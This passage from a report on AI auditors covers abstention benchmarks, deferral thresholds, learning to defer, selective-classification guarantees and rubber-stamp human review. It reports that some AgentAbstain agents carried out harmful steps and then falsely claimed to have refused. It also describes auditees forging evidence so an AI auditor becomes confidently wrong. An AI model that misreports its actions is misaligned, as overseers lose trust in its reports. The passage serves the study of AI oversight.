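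More accurate models were not reliably better at abstaining, or declining to answer. Accuracy and abstention rose together on altered school mathematics problems, but the more accurate models abstained less on questions about recent events. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) abstained about equally well. Instructions describing when to abstain helped. The models date from 2024 and 2025. The AI that marked their answers agreed with human markers only 88% of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

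*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of the same name that comes closer to audit work because its agents use tools and can change files or send payments. The test has 263 pairs of tasks. The two tasks in each pair differ in a single detail, and an agent should carry out one and abstain from the other. In one pair, the original task is to confirm that a document is the approved 2024 version and write a briefing from it. In the altered task, the file's properties give 2024 but the official register gives 2025. An agent scores only if it handles both tasks correctly, so one that always acts or always abstains scores zero.

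The 17 models averaged 45.7%. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best with 59.5%, just ahead of Claude Opus 4.7. On average, the agents were right on 80.6% of the tasks they should carry out, but only 59.1% of those they should leave alone. Missing tools were the easiest category, with an average score of 67%, and conflicting evidence was the hardest, with 28%. The low score on conflicting evidence is bad for auditing, because much of the job is comparing sources that ought to agree.

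In the categories where the problem came to light only during the work, 74% of the failures came after a tool had already shown the agent the problem. In 17.8% of all runs that called for abstention, the agent held back from the harmful step but did not say it was abstaining. This does no damage in the test, but in an audit nobody would know there was a judgment to take over. In another 2.6% of these runs, the agent did what it should not have done and then claimed to have refused.

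Liu and colleagues submitted their results in May 2026. Stronger agents have appeared since, but they may not be better at abstaining. When Liu and colleagues compared model generations, newer Claude and Gemini models were better at abstaining, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models were better at acting but worse at abstaining. An upgrade that improves an AI auditor's verdicts could therefore make it hand back fewer of the cases it should.

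### Training and steering models to abstain

Researchers can improve abstention quickly, at least in small models. Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, observed that Qwen3-4B often identified a missing fact in its reasoning and then made one up. They improved its abstention in ten training steps, using a single unanswerable problem about the price of a payphone call with the initial rate left out. They trained the model to behave like a copy of itself that had instructions to abstain when a question was unanswerable.

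After training, the model correctly handled 86.1% of the unanswerable questions in a 744-question test, up from 47.0%. It also abstained on 3.2% of the questions it could have answered, up from zero, and its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 90.6% to 87.1%. With the instruction but no training, the original model correctly handled 74.8% of the unanswerable questions and abstained on only 0.6% of those it could have answered.

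Whether the training is worthwhile depends on how often evidence is missing. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 judgments in an audit lack the evidence to decide them, and that the same rates apply. The original model would abstain on about 9 of the 20, the model with the instruction on 15, and the trained model on 17. But the instruction would also send people about 6 judgments that the AI could have decided, and the training would send them about 31. Compared with the instruction, the training would add 2 correct abstentions and about 25 needless ones. If half of the judgments lacked evidence, the training would look much better.

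Steering changes a model while it runs, without retraining it. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, compared a model's internal activations on questions that did and did not call for abstention, then added the difference to its activations as it ran. The model abstained more on ambiguous questions and on questions about invented people and works, but also on questions it could answer.

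Itai and colleagues derived separate adjustments for abstaining because of ambiguity, missing knowledge and harmful requests, but each adjustment also affected the other kinds of abstention. In a safety review, an adjustment meant to make the AI admit ignorance might also make it refuse to review more attack logs. Li and Gu report that their training left refusals of harmful requests intact, so this side effect depends on the method.

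Zhang and colleagues question whether AI needs special training to abstain. An AI that withholds a fixed share of its answers can make fewer errors either by answering better or by choosing better which answers to withhold. The researchers separated these effects for TruthRL, a well-known training method, and found that 84.3% of the answers the TruthRL model withheld would have been wrong. The figure was 84.6% for an ordinary model with a good confidence filter, so TruthRL's advantage came from better answers.

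They therefore trained models only for accuracy and added a filter. At the same coverage, this combination had an average error rate 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's and 8.1 and 9.4 points lower than those of two other methods. The margin over TruthRL is small, and the combination won only 17 of 27 comparisons.

For an audit, the filter's main advantage is that a team can adjust its caution by changing the threshold. TruthRL's coverage barely moved even when the researchers retrained the model with different rewards for abstaining, so a team that wanted more caution with medical devices than with expense claims would have difficulty getting it from such a model.

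### Evidence unlike the calibration data

An AI that is well calibrated on one set of cases may not be on another. Terven and colleagues fitted their predictor on one set of trivia questions and tested it unchanged on another. Their scoring rewarded right answers, penalised wrong ones and gave nothing for abstaining. On the new set, the predictor scored higher than the simpler filter but lower than a system that never answered. Both sets consisted of short factual questions in English, so the change between them was smaller than the one an auditor faces when it moves from a retailer's invoices to a shipping company's contracts.

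A change in the base rate alone can make a well-calibrated AI badly calibrated. Suppose an AI reports faults with 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time in a test where half of the payments are faulty. In an audit where 2% are faulty, the same reports will be right only about 16% of the time. The designer can correct for this with arithmetic if the new base rate is known, but no such correction exists when the documents themselves differ from those in the test.

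A statistical gate's guaranteed error limit also does not carry over to cases unlike those used to calibrate it. Terven and colleagues note that one such guarantee assumes exchangeable cases, which roughly means that new cases come from the same source as the calibration cases and that their order carries no information. A new client, accounting system or language can break that assumption. Before relying on the AI's stated confidence in such an audit, a team needs to have people decide a sample of the new cases and compare the results with that confidence. Until then, it is safer to hand back cases that differ visibly from the calibration cases, even when the AI's stated confidence is high. Terven and colleagues cite earlier work in which a predictor did better after it was given examples from outside its original field, so a varied calibration set also helps.

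### An auditee that makes a verdict look easy

None of these tests of confidence included anyone trying to make the AI confidently wrong. An auditee may have good reason to try. It chooses which documents to submit and how to word them, and it can often buy access to the model the auditor uses. It could rewrite a weak safety argument until the model approved it with high confidence. If it drafts the argument with a similar model, it might also benefit from the preference Goel and colleagues found in AI judges for output from models like themselves.

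Calibration figures may not reveal the problem. In the payments case, the AI passed 868 payments, including 3 with neat, forged signatures. Suppose it stated 99% confidence in each one. It was right on 99.7% of them, so a calibration check would show it to be slightly underconfident, even though it was wrong about every forgery. Calibration is an average over a group, so a few deliberate faults barely affect it when the group is large and the other cases are honest.

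Ranking ordinary errors better would not solve the problem of forged evidence, because ordinary errors tend to come from evidence that looks difficult, and a forger makes the evidence look easy. The team needs safeguards that do not depend on the AI's confidence, such as handing back every favourable verdict that lacks support from a source outside the auditee's control. It can also have people check a random sample of the most confident verdicts, since an auditee that has learned what makes the AI confident still cannot predict which verdicts will be checked.

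## Setting the threshold for handing a judgment back

Once an AI auditor can estimate its chance of error, the designer has to set a threshold for how high that chance may be before a person takes over. The threshold does not apply to reserved judgments, which always go to a person. The estimates must match the AI's measured error rates, so if the AI is overconfident, the designer first has to correct its estimates.

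### Comparing the cost of an error with the cost of a review

The oldest rule is that a machine should abstain when the expected loss from its best answer exceeds the loss from abstaining. Chow derived it in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) for pattern recognition, the study of machines that sort inputs such as images into classes. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) restates it in the general form given here.

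Suppose a wrong verdict on a supplier contract costs £10,000 on average, and a human auditor's review costs £200. If the AI's chance of error is *p*, letting it decide costs *p* × £10,000 on average. That is more than £200 when *p* is above 2%, so under Chow's rule the AI hands back every judgment it has more than a 2% chance of getting wrong.

This calculation assumes that the reviewer is always right. Let *h* be the person's chance of error, *R* the cost of a review and *C* the cost of a wrong verdict. A review then costs *R* + *h* × *C* on average, and the AI should hand the judgment back only if

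*p* − *h* > *R* / *C*.

If the person errs on 3% of such cases, the threshold is 3% + 2%, or 5%. If the person errs on 10%, it is 12%.

The difference matters over a whole audit. Take the well-calibrated AI that made 1,000 judgments, with an error rate of 1% on 500 of them, 10% on 300, 30% on 150 and 40% on 50. The total cost of errors and reviews depends on which of these groups go to a person:

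| Judgments that go to a person | Total cost if the person errs on 3% | Total cost if the person errs on 10% |
|---|---|---|
| None | £1,000,000 | £1,000,000 |
| The 200 with error rates of 30% and 40% | £450,000 | £590,000 |
| Those 200 and the 300 with an error rate of 10% | £300,000 | £650,000 |
| All 1,000 | £500,000 | £1,200,000 |

The AI should hand back 500 judgments to the more accurate reviewer but only 200 to the less accurate one, who errs on 10%. Chow's 2% threshold would hand back 500 in either case, wasting £60,000 with the less accurate reviewer.

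The figure for *h* has to come from the kind of case the AI hands back. A human auditor who errs on 3% of all payments may err on 20% of those with illegible signatures, and the threshold for those payments would then be 22%.

Designers often have only a rough idea of what a wrong verdict costs. With a reviewer who errs on 3% of cases, the threshold is 7% if a wrong verdict costs £5,000 and 4% if it costs £20,000. Even at £10 million it stays just above 3%, because below 3% the reviewer is more likely to be wrong than the auditor. It is therefore worth measuring the reviewer's error rate before debating the cost of a wrong verdict. When errors are that expensive, improving the review, perhaps by adding a second specialist, will usually help more than lowering the threshold.

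### Different costs for missed faults and false alarms

A missed fault often costs far more than a false alarm. Suppose missing an unapproved payment costs £10,000 and wrongly reporting an approved one costs £1,000. A review still costs £200, and the reviewer misses 3% of unapproved payments and wrongly reports 3% of approved ones.

Let *q* be the AI's estimate of the chance that a payment is faulty. The average costs of its three options are:

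- passing the payment: £10,000 × *q*
- reporting it as faulty: £1,000 × (1 − *q*)
- handing it back: £200 + £300 × *q* + £30 × (1 − *q*)

Passing is cheapest when *q* is below about 2.4%, and reporting is cheapest when it is above about 60.6%. The AI should hand the payment back when *q* is between those figures. It therefore has to be nearly 98% sure before it passes a payment, but only about 61% sure before it reports one. If both mistakes cost £10,000, it would have to be 95% sure before doing either.

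*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) describes an arrangement in which two thresholds on one score divide cases into a clear no, a clear yes and a middle range that goes to a person. If an organisation allows only people to accuse an employee, it drops the upper threshold and sends every suspected fault to a person.

### When reviewers run out of hours

These rules apply when a reviewer is available for every judgment worth handing back. Otherwise, the team has to choose among those judgments, and the AI's chance of error is a poor guide to which should come first. In the following example, a reviewer has four and a half hours, and each hour costs £100.

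| Judgment | AI's chance of error | Person's chance of error | Cost of a wrong verdict | Hours | Expected saving | Saving per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a disputed claim | 30% | 25% | £10,000 | 2 | £300 | £150 |
| Expense category | 20% | 5% | £2,000 | 0.5 | £250 | £500 |
| Date of a sale | 10% | 2% | £10,000 | 1 | £700 | £700 |
| Terms of a large loan | 4% | 1% | £50,000 | 3 | £1,200 | £400 |

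The expected saving is (*p* − *h*) × *C*, less the cost of the review. A reviewer who starts with the riskiest judgments will complete the first three, save £1,250 and have too little time left for the loan. A reviewer who starts with the highest saving per hour will leave out the disputed claim instead and save £2,150. The claim is the judgment the AI is most likely to get wrong, but the reviewer is nearly as likely to get it wrong.

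*Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea on 720 answers to questions about financial reports and scientific claims. Half of the answers were wrong, and reviewers had time to check 144. The researchers ranked the answers either by risk alone or by risk multiplied by how easily a reviewer could correct the answer and how much the error mattered. The two rankings found about 142 and 144 wrong answers, respectively. But the ranking by risk alone included only about 43 that reviewers could correct with the available evidence, compared with 102 for the other ranking.

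An audit team should be careful about copying this formula. Park and colleagues planted the errors and assigned the scores for ease of correction themselves, and they used no human reviewers. In the run they broke down by type of error, their ranking left all 60 answers that overstated the scope of a claim unreviewed, because such errors are hard to correct. An auditor only has to recognise an overstated safety claim and withhold approval, not correct it. The difference between the AI's error rate and the person's is therefore a better measure of what a review would achieve.

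The threshold should also rise as cases pile up. Suppose each day's delay costs £20 per case and reviewers finish ten cases a day. With 50 cases waiting, another case will wait about five days, which raises the cost of its review from £200 to £300 and the threshold from 5% to 6%. With 200 cases waiting, the threshold would be 9%. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) derives a rule that also counts the delay to cases that have not yet arrived. In its tests on medical exam questions, taking the queue into account made no difference when reviewers could keep up, but it was essential for keeping costs low when they could not.

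Their system has to estimate the AI's accuracy while it runs, and it gets feedback on a verdict only when a person reviews the case. If the first ten verdicts at some confidence level happen to be right, a simple system will estimate the AI's accuracy at that level as 100%, stop handing such cases back, and never get the reviews that could correct the estimate.

Saketos and colleagues avoid this by assuming the lowest accuracy reasonably consistent with the results so far. By their formula, in a run of 1,000 cases, ten correct verdicts out of ten would count as only about 41% accuracy, and 100 out of 100 as about 92%. The system therefore keeps asking for reviews until it has good evidence. Their method assumes that the experts are always right and that the AI's accuracy at each level never changes. An audit team would need to add the experts' error rate to the rule and keep checking random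 samples of the verdicts it accepts.

Reviewers' accuracy can also change during the day. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) describes a system that accounts for how many cases a person has already handled and keeps the workload within set limits. If a reviewer errs on 3% of cases in the morning and 10% in the evening, the threshold in our example should rise from 5% to 12%. A team that can't postpone the evening's cases would do better to find another reviewer.

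### Training a system to choose who decides

A designer can train a system on past cases to choose between the AI and the person, instead of calculating a threshold from separate error rates. Researchers call this *learning to defer*. Madras and colleagues proposed it because ordinary abstention methods don't account for what happens after the model abstains. In their example, a model is poor at detecting a type of skin cancer that lacks pigment, so it passes those patients to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at detecting it, the model should make the diagnosis despite its uncertainty.

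The training loss counts the model's error when the model decides and the person's error when the person decides, and the system learns to minimize the total. Madras and colleagues proved that if the person's expected loss is the same on every case, this method is equivalent to abstaining with a fixed penalty, as in Chow's rule. It improves on that rule only where people are better at some cases than at others.

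*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) treats "defer" as one more answer the model can give. Each training case includes the right answer and the expert's answer. The model always gets credit for answering correctly, but gets credit for deferring only if the expert was right. The paper proves that, with enough data and a flexible enough model, this training leads to the best possible rule, under which the expert decides whenever they are at least as likely as the model to be right. The training can also include a fixed penalty for asking the expert.

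Mozannar and Sontag show that training a model first, estimating its confidence and the expert's separately, and letting the more confident one decide can fail when the model is simple. Suppose a small model has to check both leases and invoices, and an expert is always right about leases. A model trained on both may not do well on either. Training it together with the rule for deferring allows it to leave the leases to the expert and become good at invoices.

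This advantage is probably smaller for an audit team that uses a large language model, because the model is more flexible and the team usually can't retrain it. The team can still train a small separate component to choose between the AI's verdict and a person's. This requires past cases that each include the AI's verdict, a verdict the person reached without seeing the AI's, and a reliable answer. Much of the evidence for learning to defer comes from simulated experts. Madras and colleagues used them because real data were hard to obtain, and Mozannar and Sontag used them for chest X-rays.

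An audit team also faces a choice among several experts, and *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) offers training methods for making that choice. Unlike many earlier methods, they are guaranteed to find a perfect rule for assigning cases, given enough data, if the type of model the designer has chosen can represent one.

Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, also let the system choose what information the expert receives. Suppose a wrong verdict costs £10,000 and the team can pay £300 for a bank to confirm a balance:

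| Who decides | Fee | Error rate without confirmation | Total cost without confirmation | Error rate with confirmation | Total cost with confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior auditor | £100 | 12% | £1,300 | 4% | £800 |
| Senior auditor | £400 | 6% | £1,000 | 3% | £1,000 |

The cheapest option is the junior auditor with the bank's confirmation, but a system that chose only the person would send the case to the senior auditor. Montreuil and colleagues tested their training method on fact-checking and on a task in which the system could buy extra data. When the method could learn from every source of information on every training case, it had the lowest average cost at every fee they tried. An audit team that has measured the error rates can use the same comparison without training anything.

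### Choosing a point on the risk-coverage curve

Sometimes nobody can credibly quantify how bad an error would be. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a self-driving car that has to decide when to hand control to its driver. In such cases, the designer can set a limit on the selective risk, which is the error rate on the cases the AI decides itself, and let the AI decide as many cases as that limit allows.

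El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, gave this approach its name, *selective classification*, and studied the trade-off between risk and coverage. A risk-coverage curve shows the selective risk at each level of coverage. For the AI with 1,000 judgments, it has four points:

| Confidence needed for the AI to decide | Coverage | Errors among the AI's verdicts | Selective risk |
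|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 50% | 5 | 1.0% |
| 90% | 80% | 35 | 4.4% |
| 70% | 95% | 80 | 8.4% |
| 60% | 100% | 100 | 10.0% |

A designer can fix the costs, the highest acceptable risk or the lowest acceptable coverage. Franc and colleagues proved that all three lead to the same kind of rule, in which the AI decides when its chance of error is below some threshold and abstains when it is above. For cases exactly at the threshold, the AI may have to choose at random whether to decide. In our example, a 5% limit on the selective risk would let the AI decide the 800 judgments with at least 90% confidence and a random 20 of the 150 with 70% confidence.

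A 5% limit on selective risk is therefore much more permissive than a 5% threshold. The limit applies to the average chance of error, so the 500 very safe verdicts offset 300 with a 10% chance and 20 with a 30% chance. The 5% threshold would hand back all 320. At the costs in our example, each judgment with a 10% chance of error costs £1,000 on average if the AI decides it and £500 if the more accurate reviewer does. A designer who sets a risk limit should also look at the riskiest verdicts it allows.

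If an AI auditor's error limit is set at zero, people may have to do the whole audit. El-Yaniv and Wiener show that for some types of model and data, a system that must never make an error can be forced to abstain on everything.

### Guaranteeing a limit on the error rate

A risk-coverage curve comes from a sample, and the AI may have been lucky in that sample. To guarantee a limit on the selective risk, the designer has to allow for luck:

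1. Choose the highest acceptable risk, such as 5%, and the confidence the guarantee should have, such as 95%.
2. Draw a random sample of cases from the population that the AI will audit, and have experts establish the right answers.
3. Start with a very strict threshold and count the AI's errors among the cases it would decide itself.
4. Calculate the highest true error rate that would still produce so few errors at least 5% of the time.
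5. If that rate is within the limit, relax the threshold a little and repeat the calculation. Stop at the first failure, and keep the last threshold that passed.

Suppose the 1,000 judgments in our example are the sample. When the AI decides only the 500 with 99% confidence, it makes 5 errors, and the true error rate could be as high as about 2.1%, which passes. When it also decides those with 90% confidence, it makes 35 errors in 800. The observed rate is 4.4%, but the true rate could be as high as about 5.8%, so the designer has to keep the stricter threshold and coverage stays at 50%. With ten times as many cases and the same error rates, that upper limit would fall to about 4.8%, and the AI could decide 80% of the judgments.

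A low limit on selective risk requires a large sample, even if the AI makes no errors. Tan calculates that if the threshold is fixed in advance, it takes 299 verdicts without an error to show with 95% confidence that the selective risk is at most 1%. This is because an AI with a true error rate of 1% would get through 299 cases without an error slightly less than 5% of the time. A single error raises the requirement to 473 verdicts. A limit of 0.1% requires 2,995 verdicts without an error.

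Only verdicts the AI issues itself count towards these totals, so at 50% coverage the team would need about 600 cases with known answers for the 1% limit and 6,000 for the 0.1% limit. If an expert takes 20 minutes over each case, 6,000 cases take 2,000 hours, more than a year's work for one person.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested a version of this procedure on a network that sorts photographs into ten categories. They used about 5,000 labelled photographs to set the threshold and a similar number to check the result. Without abstaining, the network was wrong about 6.5% of the time. With an error limit of 1% and 99.9% confidence, it classified 78.6% of the test photographs and got 0.92% of those wrong. With a limit of 5%, it classified 96.0% and got 4.9% of those wrong.

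A guarantee no longer holds if the AI or the population of cases changes, and it never applies to one-off decisions. It also fails if the designer tries many thresholds on the same sample and keeps the best one, because with enough attempts some threshold will pass by luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv allow for this by making each test stricter the more tests they run. The procedure above avoids the problem by testing the thresholds in a fixed order and stopping at the first failure.

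A valid guarantee can still be useless if faults are rarer than its limit, because an AI could then meet it by passing every payment unread. The designer should therefore also limit the share of faulty cases that the AI passes by itself.

### Trust or Escalate and other ways of using several AI judges

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) applies this kind of guarantee to AI judges that compare two texts and predict which one most people would prefer. The system starts with a small, cheap model. If that model's confidence is below its threshold, the case goes to a stronger model with its own threshold, and if the strongest model's confidence is also too low, the system abstains. The system measures a model's confidence by having it imitate several human judges and checking how much the imitated judges agree.

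In a test on summaries of online posts, the researchers wanted the AI to agree with the human majority in at least 90% of the cases it decided. They used 500 labelled cases to set thresholds intended to meet that target 90% of the time, and repeated the experiment 1,000 times with different random samples.

| Method | Coverage | Runs that reached 90% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 decides every case | 100% | 0% |
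| GPT-4 decides when its stated confidence is at least 90% | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4 decides above the lowest threshold with under 10% disagreement in the sample | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| *Trust or Escalate* | 55.7% | 90.8% |

Compared with using the observed error rate, allowing for luck reduced coverage by only two percentage points and nearly doubled the share of runs that met the target. The system still missed its target in about one run in ten, as its design allows. An audit firm that used it for 50 clients, with a separate sample for each, should expect it to miss the target for up to about five of them.

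The system could also save money. On conversations with chatbots, a simpler version decided 77.6% of cases and reached 80.2% agreement. Sending every case to GPT-4 cost about five times as much and reached 77.8% agreement. The models are now old, but the method works with any model that has a useful measure of confidence.

*Trust or Escalate* guarantees that the AI's judgments agree with people's, not that those judgments are correct. If most assessors accept a certain kind of forged signature, an AI that accepts it too will count as right. An audit's labelled cases should therefore rest, wherever possible, on evidence beyond the assessors' opinions, such as a bank's confirmation or a deliberately planted fault. People also agreed less about the cases on which the system abstained, with an average of 81.5% choosing the majority answer, compared with 90.2% for the cases it decided. If only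 one person reviews such a case, a second reviewer might reject their answer.

The cost rule also applies to asking a second AI, because that is a kind of review too. A second AI costs little, but its usefulness depends on its error rate on the cases the first AI finds difficult, and models tend to make the same mistakes. Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels*, use a labelled sample to find out what each judge adds to those already on the panel. They drop judges that add nothing, use generally helpful judges on every case, and call specialists only for the types of case where those specialists help.

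In a test that included deliberately misleading answers, this method was right 73.3% of the time with about 3.5 calls per case. A panel of all seven judges was right 66.9% of the time, and the best single judge 68.2%. The method was not better on every task. For difficult mathematics, a full panel gave better probability estimates, and for two other tasks the method kept just one judge. An audit team would have to repeat the comparison on its own cases. It would also have to choose specialists using something it knows in advance, such as the type of document, because it doesn't yet know which verdicts are wrong.

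### Cases that a single threshold serves badly

A threshold can work well on average but badly for some groups of cases. Suppose an AI is at least 95% confident in its judgments of 1,000 contracts, of which 900 are in their original language and 100 are translations. It gets 18 of the originals and 20 of the translations wrong. Its overall error rate is 3.8%, which is within a 5% limit, but its error rate on the translations is 20%.

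Making the threshold stricter may not help much. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) studied five collections of images and texts in which models had learned misleading shortcuts. In one, a model had to judge how two sentences were related. When it abstained on the half of all cases where it was least confident, its accuracy rose from 65% to 75% on the worst group and from 77% to 95% on the second-worst, widening the gap between them from 12 to 20 percentage points.

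Jones and colleagues found that, on photographs of celebrities, a stricter threshold worsened a model's results for the group it already did worst on. The model had learned to use gender as a clue to hair colour, so it was often confident and wrong about people who didn't fit the pattern. As the threshold rose, it withheld some correct answers about this group and kept many wrong ones. The researchers also studied X-rays that showed fluid around the lungs. Models can learn to rely on the tube that doctors use to drain the fluid, and then miss patients who have no tube because nobody has diagnosed them yet.

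One remedy is to set a separate threshold for each group. In the contract example, the designer would calibrate the AI on translations alone and let it decide only those it is very likely to get right. *Optimum Reject Options for Prototype-based Classification* (Fischer, Hammer and Wersing, 2015) compared a single threshold with separate thresholds for different regions of the data. Separate thresholds helped simple models more than advanced ones. Chow's rule needs only one threshold when every estimate of the chance of error is accurate, so separate thresholds mainly correct for estimates that are too low in some groups.

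Setting a separate threshold for each group takes more data. To guarantee a 1% error limit in each of ten groups, the team would need at least 2,990 verdicts without an error instead of 299. Separate thresholds also can't help with a group in which the AI is more often wrong when it is more confident. The AI should hand back every judgment in that group until someone has improved the model. Jones and colleagues found that when they trained models to be about equally accurate on every group, stricter thresholds improved the results for all of them. This training required knowing which group each training case belonged to, and an audit team that buys its AI from a supplier usually can't do it.

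The reviewer's error rate may also differ between groups. If the reviewers can't read the original language of the translated contracts, they may make more mistakes on them than the AI does. Madras and colleagues similarly argue that when doctors are biased against some patients, a less biased model should hand back fewer of those patients' cases. Before changing the threshold for the contracts, the team could look for a reviewer who knows the language.

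A team can set separate thresholds only for groups it has already identified. To look for other groups, it can collect the verdicts that were wrong despite high confidence and check what they have in common, such as a supplier, template or accounting system. The team should then test any pattern on new cases, because a small set of errors will often share something by chance.

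## Keeping human review from becoming a rubber stamp

Handing a judgment back to a person helps only if that person examines it. A *rubber stamp* is a recorded approval that the reviewer would have given regardless of the evidence. Careful people can start giving such approvals without noticing, and requiring their signature does not prevent this.

### How careful review decays

Suppose an AI auditor hands back 100 payments a day to one reviewer, and 2 of the 100 lack a second manager's approval. In the first week, the reviewer opens every form, phones the managers and finds both. By the third month, the reviewer has seen thousands of harmless payments with untidy signatures. The screen shows the AI's guess for each payment, "probably approved". If the reviewer now clicks "agree" every time, 98% of the verdicts will be right and the queue will be empty by mid-morning. Nobody will complain,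 because the missed payments may not come to light for years.

Competing work makes this decline more likely. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews decades of experiments and finds that people check an automated system less when other tasks compete for their attention. This happened to experts as well as beginners, and practice did not eliminate it. The review also covers automation bias, which leads people to overlook problems the machine does not flag and to follow its wrong advice. Training and instructions did not prevent this bias, and it affected teams as well as individuals. Much of the evidence comes from simulated flying and process control, so the size of the effect may differ for people who read contracts.

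People are also more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for tools in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Spotting a tool in a picture is simpler than judging a contract, but the result suggests that reviewers, too, will catch more errors if the AI is good at ranking its verdicts by confidence. In the earlier example of an AI with 1,000 judgments, the 200 it was least confident about contained 65 errors, so a reviewer would see an error in almost every third case. An AI that ranks badly sends reviewers mostly correct judgments, which makes them worse at spotting the few errors.

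Showing reviewers an AI's recommendation helps least in the cases it hands back, because those are the ones it is likely to get wrong. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) studied an AI that looks for animals in photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. The AI was right about 97.8% of the photographs it decided itself and only 57.7% of those it handed back. Seeing its prediction for a photograph it had handed back still made people more likely to agree with it, by 11.6 percentage points when they were unsure of their own answer and by 4.5 points when they were confident.

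Time pressure can make careful review impossible. In *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?* (Hindi, 2025), Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, says that overseers are often "on a tight schedule". The best-known example is the health insurer Cigna. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (ProPublica, 2023) described software that picked out claims in which a test or treatment did not match the insurer's list for the patient's diagnosis. Cigna's doctors then signed the refusals in batches. Over two months in 2022, they refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account and said the process helped it pay for routine tests faster.

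Doctors need 100 hours to sign 300,000 decisions at 1.2 seconds each, and would need 50,000 hours at ten minutes each. Some or even most of the refusals may have been correct under the insurer's rules, but a doctor cannot read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so the signatures added nothing to the software's decisions.

Fear of blame also pushes reviewers towards agreement. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer gave 2,000 American adults one of four stories in which a doctor's decision harmed a patient. When the AI had recommended standard treatment, people held the doctor less liable for following the advice than for rejecting it. When it had recommended unusual treatment, rejecting the advice gave the doctor no similar protection. These were survey answers, not court verdicts, but a reviewer who considers how others would judge a mistake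 may well reason the same way.

Organisations can strengthen this incentive without meaning to. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes arrangements in which staff must justify in writing any decision to override the algorithm. If an objection takes half an hour to write up and an approval takes five seconds, a reviewer with doubts about 20 payments needs ten hours to object to them all. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) lists harmful incentives, along with lack of competence, among the reasons overseers may be unreliable.

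The pressures also reinforce one another. A reviewer who is short of time relies on the AI's recommendation, and their frequent agreement then looks like evidence that the AI is reliable. A manager who sees that record may raise the caseload, which leaves the reviewer even less time for each case.

### Green's case against required oversight

Green surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that they can do more harm than good. According to Green, the evidence suggests that people cannot perform the oversight these policies expect of them. By assuming otherwise, the policies make flawed algorithms look acceptable without fixing them and let agencies and suppliers shift blame to the human operators.

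Suppose a notified body wants to use an AI that misses a quarter of the dangerous faults in medical devices. If the AI issued certificates alone, hospitals and regulators would demand to know its error rate. If an assessor signs each certificate, hospitals and regulators may stop asking, even if the assessor catches almost none of the missed faults. Aoki found in 2021 that people initially trust an AI system more when they hear that a human is in the loop. An ineffective reviewer can leave patients worse off than no reviewer would, because the reviewer's presence removes the pressure to improve the AI.

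Green proposes moving the burden of proof from the individual reviewer to the institution. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then have a say before the agency could go ahead.

Other researchers accept much of this diagnosis but not the pessimism. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) read the research as mixed and name four conditions that must hold for oversight to work: the overseer needs enough power over the system and its effects, enough access to the relevant facts, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. A bored reviewer lacks the necessary self-control, and a reviewer who earns a bonus for clearing the queue may lack the right intentions.

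Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, also concede that oversight fails easily, and they warn that a bad design makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. They define effective oversight as oversight that reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and they treat it as a job that an organisation has to assign, train people for and equip. Under that definition, a signature does not show that oversight was effective, which is also Green's point.

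Deferral also avoids part of the criticism. Green's strongest evidence concerns people who oversee everything an algorithm does, whereas a reviewer in a well-designed audit decides only a few questions. But this helps only if the questions stay few and the reviewer's answers affect the outcome, and an audit that meets both conditions at first can later fail both.

Both sides therefore want evidence that a particular form of review works before anyone relies on it, but they differ over what should happen when nobody can produce that evidence. Green argues that the organisation should not use the algorithm, while Gaube and colleagues treat this as an open question. For an audit team, Green's position is the safer default wherever a missed fault could injure someone, because the team would otherwise be relying on a safeguard it has no reason to trust.

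### Judging before seeing the AI's view

The best-studied way to reduce over-reliance on AI is to make people decide before they see its recommendation. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026), a paper on how people delegate work to AI agents, cites an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in which people who had to decide first relied less on the AI, but preferred and trusted designs without that requirement. An audit firm that chooses its software by asking reviewers what they like may therefore end up with the version that makes them less careful.

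In an audit, the reviewer could first see the question and the original evidence, then record a verdict with a one-line reason. The software would show the AI's view only after that, and the reviewer could then change the verdict by adding a second reason. The firm would keep both versions so it could later check how often reviewers changed their verdicts after seeing the AI's view, and whether the changes were improvements.

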